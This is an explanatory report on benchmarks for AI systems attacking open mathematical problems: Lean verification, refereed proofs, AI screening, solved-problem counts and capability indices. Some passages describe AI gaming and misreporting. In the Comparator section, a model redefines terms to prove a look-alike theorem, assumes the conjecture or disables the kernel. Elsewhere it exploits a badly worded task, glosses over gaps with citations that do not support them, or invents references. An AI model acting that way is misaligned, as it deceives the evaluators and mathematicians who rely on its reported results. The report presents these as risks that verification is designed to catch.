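Solving most open problems requires proving a general statement, so there is no object to test. FrontierMath Erdős and OEIS Open therefore state each conjecture in Lean and require a formal proof. For 50 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, the Lean statement comes from the public library described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). AI tools wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked them. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which an AI agent built by Google researchers had translated into Lean.

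Lean's *kernel*, the program at its core, checks every step of a proof, but the evaluator also has to check that the proof is of the right theorem. Given a conjecture about primes, for example, a model could redefine "prime" to mean "odd number" and then prove a sentence that looks identical to the original.

Lean's *Comparator* describes a program designed to stop such tricks. It takes one file from the evaluator, containing the theorem with its proof left blank, and one from the model, containing the theorem with a complete proof. It then works through four steps:

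1. It compiles each file in a *sandbox*, which limits what any code hidden in the file can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It checks that the theorem is the same in both files, along with every definition that the theorem depends on.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms. A model that simply assumed the conjecture, or left a gap with Lean's placeholder for missing proofs, would fail here, because Lean records both as extra axioms.
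4. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again from the beginning, so switching off the kernel during compilation gains nothing.

The result is only as reliable as the kernel, the sandbox and Comparator. Comparator can run the proof through a second kernel, so that a false proof would have to pass both. Lean has a public test of such proof checkers, which includes invalid proofs that they should reject.

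The choice of checker made little difference in OEIS Open. An older program, SafeVerify, accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%). Comparator rejected the solutions to five of those conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted solutions to two others on which SafeVerify had run out of computing resources. That brought the total to 144 (29%).

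### Why disproofs count, and what Lean can't check

An open conjecture may be false, which would make it an impossible task if only proofs counted. Both benchmarks therefore also accept a proof of the conjecture's negation, and one of GPT-6 Astra's two successes on FrontierMath Erdős was a disproof. Accepting disproofs removes most of the unsolvable items that are a problem for verifier-based tests. The exception is a conjecture that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

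A poorly worded task can let a model pass without settling the conjecture. For example, an evaluator might ask the model to fill in a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to its answer. The model could put the conjecture itself in the blank and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Lean's documentation warns that someone must inspect what goes into such blanks. The evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing two statements in advance, the conjecture and its negation, and asking for a proof of either one.

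Questions that need more than a yes-or-no answer don't fit this format well. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom turned this into three conjectures, one for each number. A proof that the answer is 5 would also disprove the other two conjectures, so a single discovery could settle three of the 68 items.

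Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. OEIS Open limits this risk by using conjectures about whole numbers, which require few complicated definitions. Google's researchers had people review the 44 conjectures that their system solved, and found no mistranslations. With so small a sample, the true mistranslation rate among solved conjectures could be as high as about 7%. It is probably lower among the unsolved ones, since a mistranslated conjecture is usually easier to settle. Adamczewski did no further checking and expects some of the 492 to be mistranslated. He argues that such errors are unlikely to favour one model strongly over another, which is reasonable, but they make the percentage solved less meaningful.

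A model also has to translate its argument into Lean, which can take more work than finding the argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems to formalise that result. Scientific American reports that an AI system turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines. Formalisations are long partly because a paper can cite a standard result in a sentence, while a model has to formalise that result itself if Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, doesn't include it.

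A failed attempt in Lean therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the mathematical idea. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. Epoch chose not to use Lean in FrontierMath: Open Problems partly for this reason and partly because models might exploit bugs in Lean. But when Lean accepts a proof of a correctly translated conjecture, there is very little doubt that the proof is correct.

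### Proofs that experts read

First Proof has mathematicians grade proofs written in ordinary language. Its problems come from the contributors' own research, and the contributors have solved them but not published the solutions, so each problem is known to be solvable. The graders still can't grade a model's proof by comparing it with the contributor's, because a correct proof may take a completely different approach.

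In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems and kept the answers encrypted (*First Proof*, 2026). They had no formal grading scheme. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check. A wrong proof can also be convincing. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the company first believed that its answer to the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

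Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a much stricter process. Contributors had to supply a proof of at most eight pages, which another expert checked. They also tried their problems on several leading models, and the organisers dropped two problems that these tests showed could be solved easily using published work. The organisers then ran four AI systems on the ten problems without human help and received 39 solutions.

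Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees were unsure how to classify an error, the organisers asked whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction themselves. If they would, the revision counted as minor.

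The referees often found that a solution covered the routine steps in detail but skimmed over the hardest one, sometimes by calling it standard or by citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. A reader who judged by overall polish would miss such a gap. But even specialists don't always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) offers indirect evidence of this, because it turned the referees' reports into a test for automatic graders and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. That makes the test's answer key more reliable, but it also removes the borderline proofs on which an automatic grader would be most likely to fail.

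The third round, in October 2026, allowed problems with proofs of up to twelve pages, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). It also changed the grading. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counted as correct and zero given for submitting nothing on a problem. A bad proof can therefore score lower than no proof, which makes sense because an expert has to spend time finding the mistake. If a correct proof scores 1 and a worthless one scores −1, submitting raises a system's expected score only when its proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

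### Models that screen answers for people

Expert time is scarce, so *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to discard bad answers before people looked at them. The questions came from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Rules about age, views and votes reduced these to 33,916. Language models then removed questions that seemed vague, subjective or too easy, which left 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

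Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. A model can reject a wrong answer by finding one false step, whereas answering an open question may require an idea that nobody has had. Nie and colleagues tested this on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of them correctly and judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time.

These two figures aren't really comparable, however. Most of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right more than 65% of the time. Better measures are *precision*, the share of passed answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct answers that pass.

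The screening method with the highest precision used two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model guessed what question an answer was responding to and compared it with the real one, then checked the facts and logic, and finally judged whether the answer was correct. It repeated every check three times, and a single failure was enough to reject the answer. The percentages that Nie and colleagues report for 500 answers imply these counts:

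| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the screening | 16 | 24 |
| Rejected | 49 | 411 |

Screening would have cut the number of answers people had to read from 500 to 40 and raised the share of correct ones from 13% to 40% (16 of 40, the precision). But it also rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers, keeping only 16 of 65 (a recall of about 25%). Stricter screening didn't reliably help. When Nie and colleagues made o3 repeat each check five times instead of three, both precision and recall fell.

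Results on the unsolved questions were worse. At least one answer passed for 144 of the 500 questions, and people checked 91 of these and found correct answers to ten, or 11%. Lower precision is expected on harder questions. If only 3% of all the answers were correct, instead of 13%, the error rates in the table would mean that about 12% of the answers that passed would be correct. A common mistake that the screening missed was citing references that don't exist.

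The share of answers that pass is therefore a poor measure of a model's ability. On UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, GPT-5 has the highest pass rate, 17.6%, but people have confirmed none of its answers. They have confirmed four from o3 Pro, which has a pass rate of 15.0%. People haven't checked every answer, so GPT-5's zero may partly reflect a lack of reviewers.

Screening doesn't reliably rank models either. When Nie and colleagues compared six screening methods on questions with known answers, four of the five models came first under at least one method. Simple methods also overrated answers from the judge's own model family, though the multi-stage version with o3 largely removed this bias. Remeli and Hardt got much steadier rankings by having a weak judge compare two answers instead of grading each one separately, but a comparison can't show that either answer solves the problem.

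More recent benchmarks use models as the final graders. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which covers theoretical computer science, three runs of GPT-5.5 read each proof, and at least two must accept it. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct, but with so small a sample, the true share of wrong proofs among those accepted could be as high as 26%. The check also doesn't show how often the graders reject correct proofs.

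*OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses four models to independently judge each answer as solved, partly solved or unsolved, and to classify partial results as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough. This gives credit for progress that would earn none under pass-or-fail grading, but deciding whether a partial result matters takes more judgement than finding an error in a proof.

### Which research each method can reach

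Verifiers work well for constructions, numerical records, formulas and algorithms. FrontierMath: Open Problems is weighted towards combinatorics and number theory for this reason, and Epoch notes that AI may be unusually good at problems of this type. A verifier can't check a general theory or an explanation of why an object can't exist.

Lean can grade both, as long as someone can state the result using Mathlib's definitions, with at most a few short additions. But the two Lean benchmarks accept only a complete proof or disproof. If a model showed that a conjecture implied the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, mathematicians might accept that as the best available answer for now, but the model would still score zero.

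Referees can read work that is hard to formalise and judge its originality and clarity. In practice, First Proof is limited to problems with short proofs, which excludes research that takes a hundred pages or several years. Screening by models covers the widest range of subjects outside mathematics. UQ includes questions about history and requests to identify novels from half-remembered plots, but people still have to confirm the answers, and for some questions few people are qualified to do so.

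All of these benchmarks start from a question that somebody else has asked. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for testing that skill. Adamczewski and Bloom, who use Paul Erdős's problems, likewise note that mathematicians admired him as much for his questions as for his theorems.

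## What have models achieved on unsolved problems, and what does the count measure?

The best controlled result so far comes from FrontierMath Erdős. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra attempted each of the 68 conjectures once and settled two. The other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. Bloom had picked problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found them. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then.

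### Two, five or seventeen of the same 68

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Astra settled five of the conjectures over all its attempts. In the table, a network is a set of points with links between some of them.

| Erdős problem | Rough content of the conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
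| 1 | If all subsets of *n* whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup> | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A network can need infinitely many colours even if every finite part is extremely close to needing only two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from *n* numbers have far more than log *n* different prime factors between them | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
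| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 occurs as a growth rate in a certain family of network problems | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A score of two against zero could easily be luck. If two equally able models differed on exactly two problems, a given one of them would win both a quarter of the time. But the repeat attempts show that Astra's lead on problems 74 and 126 is real. After the official run, Astra solved them again in all eight further attempts, always for less than $300. The other four models each tried both problems once and solved neither.

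The number of problems solved also depends on the budget. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than the official limit of $300. Astra had disproved problem 1 during the official run, but the software calculated the cost using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half of Astra's. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost as $405 and removed the problem from the score.

The count also depends on how many attempts a model gets. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. But more attempts don't help with every problem. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none.

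Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page records that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from any source, human or AI. OpenAI released more than 700 proofs that month, which solved many of them at once. The number of these problems that AI has solved could therefore be given as two, five or close to 17, but only the count of two comes from a comparison in which every model had the same budget.

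### From 3% to more than half, depending on the problems

Bloom chose famous and difficult problems. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, instead drew a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers, using a data set they call OpenConjecture. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those that Sol left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that remained. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Fresh copies of the same models reviewed these answers and accepted about 105 of them (84%).

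Google DeepMind's results fall at the other end. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 one of the company's teams ran an agent on 353 Erdős conjectures already stated in Lean, and the agent settled nine. OpenAI's October release falls in between. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and the model solved or made progress on 372.

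| Problems | Solver | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős conjectures with Lean statements | Google DeepMind's agent | 2.5% |
| 68 difficult Erdős conjectures chosen by Bloom | GPT-6 Astra | 3% |
| About 4,000 problems chosen by OpenAI | Unreleased OpenAI model | 9%, including partial progress |
| 82 problems in *OpenProblemBench*, from mathematics and theoretical physics | GPT-6 Astra | 14% |
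| 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences in OEIS Open | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% |
| 200 random conjectures from recent papers | Three GPT models in turn | About 52% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the solvers and the grading differ from row to row. GPT-6 Astra alone scored 3% on one set and 14% on another. The second set may be easier, but it also uses AI graders, which don't require a proof in Lean.

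Random sampling prevents researchers from picking only the problems that AI can solve, but it brings in many that nobody has thought about for long. Jenne and colleagues had a model classify the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds, and it labelled about 60% "off-the-shelf", meaning objects that a specialist would try early on. Some counterexamples relied on careless wording in the conjectures. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a network with a single point, which the model called a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who wrote those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. In the third round, where only the harder conjectures remained, the counterexamples usually took more work.

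It can be unclear how many problems a result resolves. DeepMind's agent settled nine conjectures, which belong to seven numbered Erdős problems because some problems have several parts or variants. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

First Proof avoids some of these difficulties because its contributors had already solved the problems. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems gave a passing answer on seven of the ten problems. Combining systems in this way can inflate a score. If four systems each had an independent 25% chance on every problem, at least one would succeed on 68% of them. The effect was small here, since the best system alone got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

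*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that a later system, Ansatz, solved all ten problems of the second round with web search switched off, but by then the problems had been public since June.

### What a list of solved problems leaves out

Most of the impressive results come from outside any benchmark. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes that announcements of such results often don't disclose the failed attempts, the cost, the help that people gave, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody has tried different models on the same problems.

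The failures matter because a lab that solves ten problems out of 20 and one that solves ten out of 2,000 can publish the same list of solutions. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted Tao describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." OpenAI's October release is better than most in this respect because its 372 results can be compared with a total of about 4,000. But the model was unreleased, so outsiders couldn't run it on other problems or test a rival model under the same conditions.

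Surveys of published papers have the same bias. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Only 103 remained open and 93 were partly resolved, but mathematicians rarely write papers about problems they made no progress on. A language model assigned these labels from the papers' own descriptions, without checking the mathematics.

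People can contribute a lot without writing any of the proof. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, solved several Erdős problems with GPT-5.2 and later models. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. They also chose which problems to try and had experts check the results.

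The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, raises the same question at the highest level of difficulty. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but Lean doesn't record who had which idea. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is conclusive evidence that a mathematician and an AI model can together solve a problem this difficult, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed or what Claude would do alone.

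The most embarrassing mistakes have come from overlooking published solutions. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post. Barreto and Price made a similar mistake that Christmas, when they posted a proof for problem 333 and learned within hours that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Another DeepMind team went through 700 supposedly open Erdős problems in January 2026 and reported new solutions to four and forgotten ones to nine. Finding a forgotten solution is useful to mathematicians, but it takes a different ability from solving the problem.

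Testing models on a fixed set of open problems, with one budget, no human guidance and published failures, addresses most of this, though it deals less fully with prior literature. Adamczewski points out that a solution can't leak into training data before anyone has found it, but a model may still find it by slightly adjusting a known technique.

### Which solutions are important enough to count?

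Epoch AI grades each problem in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* before it is solved, as moderately interesting, a solid result, a major advance or a breakthrough. In its January 2026 announcement, Epoch AI called the benchmark "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems. Grading in advance was meant to stop people from deciding, after AI had solved a problem, that it had been trivial all along.

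The first solution that Epoch counted was to a conjecture about hypergraphs, a generalisation of networks. The mathematician Will Brian had contributed the conjecture from a 2019 paper he wrote with Paul Larson. The two had failed to solve it then and in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Barreto and Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian had rated the problem moderately interesting and planned to write up the solution for publication.

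On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. Epoch's changelog shows that it had dropped another problem in March for a similar reason, after an AI system produced a solution to that one too.

Both removals look like changing the criteria after seeing the results, which preregistration should prevent, though there is a reasonable case for the July one. Epoch's minimum standard now requires a problem to be at least ten years old, so a conjecture from 2019 fails it no matter who proves it. However, the January announcement mentioned no such minimum. Almost any problem looks easier once someone has solved it, so to avoid bias, Epoch would have to re-examine the unsolved problems as strictly as the solved ones.

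A count of solutions also covers only the first part of what mathematicians want. Tao says that after a proof is produced, people check it, explain it clearly, absorb its ideas into their own work and eventually put it into textbooks. He warns that AI may produce proofs faster than mathematicians can do any of this. The October release fits that description. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls it the "Mathpocalypse" and reports that mathematicians were still trying to digest its papers in November.

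### Who gets the credit?

Two problems in August 2026 forced Epoch AI to decide what "solved by AI" means. One was to find a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M<sub>23</sub>, one of 26 exceptional structures called sporadic groups. Huang, Jackson and colleagues found one of degree 23 and reported it in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*. They write that mathematicians settled the other 25 cases between 1984 and 1989. Epoch AI had rated a solution as a major advance on its *Inverse Galois* page.

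The six mathematicians had worked with AI. Epoch counted a problem as solved by AI only if AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it relied on the mathematicians' accounts. One said it was practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning, and another said people had made some of the most important decisions. On 11 August, Epoch marked the problem as solved by humans.

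A day later Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix with 668 rows as solved by AI. Alpöge had announced it in a social media post, along with matrices that filled every other gap up to size 2,000. *New Hadamard matrices* (2026) quotes him as crediting "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude. People and AI had worked together on both problems, but Epoch reached opposite verdicts. AI may well have contributed more to the matrix than to the polynomial, but the six mathematicians had also explained in more detail what people did. A rule like this makes the count depend on how much authors disclose.

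In September, Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve alone. It moved several problems that had counted as human solutions to the new label, and recommends counting them as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. A plot of AI solutions over time could therefore show a jump in September caused by the change in definition.

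Assigning credit among models is no easier. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved Brian's problem, Epoch ran other models on it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and the ordinary GPT-5.4 each solved it at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 Pro came first because two people happened to try it on the problem. Epoch acknowledges that a benchmark that credits only the first solution can't produce a score for comparing models.

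### Will the unsolved problems run out?

A quarter of the FrontierMath Erdős problems had solutions about two months after the benchmark appeared. If that pace continued, half would have solutions within five months of the benchmark's launch. But much of the increase came from one release, so the pace isn't a reliable guide. In commentary that Epoch AI published for its other benchmark, Bloom writes that he expects each new generation of models to bring a batch of solutions, followed by a long lull. Problems in smaller sets also get solved quickly. Other researchers solved two of those in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) before the paper was finished.

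Once somebody publishes a solution, a later model may learn it in training. FrontierMath: Open Problems retires solved problems, while FrontierMath Erdős keeps them. For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom propose leaving out problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. The models they had evaluated by late October don't require this, because the latest cutoff among them is June 2026.

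The proposal keeps the comparison fair but discards most of the test's results so far. For a model with a November cutoff, it would remove at least 17 problems. By 29 October nobody had solved the remaining 51, so every model tested before then scores zero on them, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5. The test could still show that the new model is better than both, but it could no longer show that Astra was better than GPT-5.5. Epoch replies that the solved problems still have some value, because a new model that fails a problem that an earlier model solved is probably weaker at mathematics.

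*OpenFrontiers* (2026) reuses problems after they are solved. It has 90 open problems and a separate set of 110 that were open at the start of 2026 but have since been solved. Models can try to rediscover those solutions, and evaluators know that each problem can be solved. Four problems have already moved from the open set to the solved one, including whether the number ζ(5) is irrational. The rediscovery set only works for models whose training data ends before the solutions appeared, so it becomes less useful as newer models are released, as do forecasting tests built on past events.

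By 21 June 2026, OpenConjecture had 1,924 conjectures that seemed to be genuinely open, most from papers posted since February, and Jenne and colleagues add more every week. Problems that many people have tried and failed to solve are much scarcer. A conjecture published in 2026 won't meet Epoch's ten-year minimum until 2036. Mathematicians may also put less effort into open problems. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". If others do the same, the fact that a problem is still open will be weaker evidence that it's hard.

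Nobody can be sure how hard an open problem is. Epoch asked contributors how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving their problems. The answers ran from a week to ten years, and contributors generally stressed that these guesses might be no better than noise. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, illustrates why. The conjecture is that any network with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree with *k* points, as long as *n* is at least *k*. A tree is a connected network without loops.

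Astra's proof counts one thing in two ways. Put the points in any order, and pick a later point that has a link to the first one. There are exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ways to do this. Astra also showed that if the network doesn't contain some tree with *k* points, there are at most (*k* − 2)*n*! ways. Therefore

$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n! \quad\text{and so}\quad m \le \frac{(k-2)n}{2}$$

A network with more links than that must contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Mathematicians had missed it for more than 60 years, so a problem's age and fame don't reliably show how hard it is.

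A problem can't be used to compare models until at least one of them solves it. Epoch partly addresses this in two ways. It has easier "warm-up" versions of its problems, with known solutions. The models of January 2026 could generally solve these but made little progress on the open versions. Epoch also advises readers to look at the hardest tier in which AI has solved anything, rather than at a percentage.

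That advice works well for problems that have no solution, which would hold down a percentage forever. But if AI stops solving problems in the top tier, nobody can tell whether it has reached its limit or only unsolvable problems are left. Daniel Litt, who helped select the problems, accepts that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated." Doubtful cases sometimes turn out to be solvable. Epoch AI had kept one such case, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model disproved in papers dated 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

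## How can scores from different years be compared when the test keeps changing?

Sets of open problems shrink as people and models solve them, refreshed tests replace their questions, and rating sites add new models. Scores from 2024 and 2026 therefore often come from different tests. *Linking* puts these scores on one scale by using items or models that the tests share.

### Two scores of 60%

Suppose an older model scored 60% on the old version of a test, and a newer model scores 60% on the new version. Fifty items appear in both versions. The older model got 50% of those right and the newer model gets 73%, which puts the newer model's ability one logit higher. Since both models scored 60% on their own versions, the new version must be one logit harder.

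This lets the organisers convert the newer model's score. A score of 60% has log odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. On the old version, which is one logit easier, the log odds would be 1.41, and the newer model would score

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.41}} \approx 80\%$$

Running the same models on both versions can link the scores, just as shared items can. If the organisers ran the older model on the new version, it would score about 36%, and the drop from 60% would again show a difference of one logit.

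SWE-rebench scores from early 2026 can be roughly linked in this way. Between the January and February batches, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.56 logits, GPT-5.2 0.55 and GLM-5 0.84. If none of the models changed, the February test was about 0.65 logits easier, and a new model that scored 60% in February would have scored about 44% in January. The gains differ because the batches were small, and perhaps because the new testing rules helped GLM-5 more than the others.

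Linking through items assumes that the shared items are as hard for the newer model as they were for the older one. But these items have been public the longest, so the newer model is more likely to have seen them in training. If it had memorised a fifth of them, it would be only about 0.7 logits more able than the older model, and its score of 60% on the new version would be equivalent to about 75% on the old version instead of 80%. The method also treats ability as a single number. If the newer model is much better at coding but no better at history, the result depends on which kind of item the two versions share.

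Even when these assumptions hold, a link based on a few items is imprecise. With 50 shared items and one model on each side, the link's standard error is about 0.43 logits, so the converted score in the example could be from 64% to 90%. Testing more models on the shared items reduces this error.

Errors also build up over a chain of versions. Consecutive monthly versions of LiveBench share about five-sixths of their questions, but versions six months apart share almost none, so a comparison across several years has to link many versions in sequence. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2 logits, the standard error over twelve links is about 0.7 logits (0.2 × √12). Errors that are always in the same direction, like those from contamination, add up faster. A bias of 0.1 logits per link grows to 1.2 logits over twelve links, which is more than the difference between the two models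 in the example.

### Joining 38 benchmarks on one scale

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) applies linking to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so most models had no score on most benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

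$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is the item response formula with a slope added and a whole benchmark in place of an item. *C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability and *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α<sub>b</sub> is high if the benchmark's items are about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once models reach that level. It is low if the items range from easy to very hard. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores.

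No single benchmark could cover the same range as the index. GPT-2 is much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath. o1 and o3 would both get nearly perfect scores on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. The index can still compare GPT-2 with o3, as long as models of intermediate strength have results on both easy and hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

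The result depends on which benchmarks are included. Claude models beat the formula's predictions on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and several fell short of them on GeoBench, which uses images. Adding more coding tests would therefore raise Claude's position even if no model changed. Splitting a benchmark in half would also double its weight, because the method uses each benchmark's average score, not results on individual items.

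### Why the index has no natural zero or unit

Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves every difference *C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>* the same, so the formula predicts the same scores. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The data therefore can't determine where zero is or how large one unit is, so somebody has to choose both.

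Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index uses larger numbers. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. Only these two models have no margin of error, so they are apparently the scale's fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. Because zero is arbitrary on both scales, GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23°C isn't 15% hotter than 20°C.

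Old scores can also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 points in an earlier version and 153.06 with the September data. The difference is well within the margin of error, but comparing one model's score from an old chart with another's from a new chart mixes two different fits.

### Is progress speeding up?

The index can show acceleration even though its zero and unit are arbitrary. If a score rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, it is rising twice as fast, and that would still be true if every point were worth half as much. But the comparison requires a point near the top of the scale to represent as much ability as a point near the bottom.

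This matters for an important recent claim about how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR relied on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

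The public index allows a rough check. The table uses the best scores near the start and end of each period, first for Anthropic's models and then for all models.

| Best model from | Points per year, March 2024 to October 2025 | Points per year, October 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Any developer | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 |

Each row is based on only three models, with margins of error of about two to four points, so the ratios are imprecise, but they show the same pattern as METR's. Part of the difference between the rows comes from Anthropic catching up, as its best model was 3.4 points behind GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and led the index by June 2026. METR offers two other explanations: earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or those models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

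The table also leaves out unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

It is harder to check whether the steps are equal, because the same results can show steady or accelerating progress depending on the scale. Suppose the best time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 in one year and to 300 in the next. Progress was ten times as fast in the second year if measured in minutes, but constant if measured in doublings. On the difficulty scale of Nguyen and Fithian, where tasks of 3 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, progress sped up, though not by a factor of ten.

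ECI scores rise roughly in a straight line and time horizons rise exponentially, but Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Consistent with this, Ho and colleagues found that an increase of one unit on their original scale went with a time horizon about 40 times as long.

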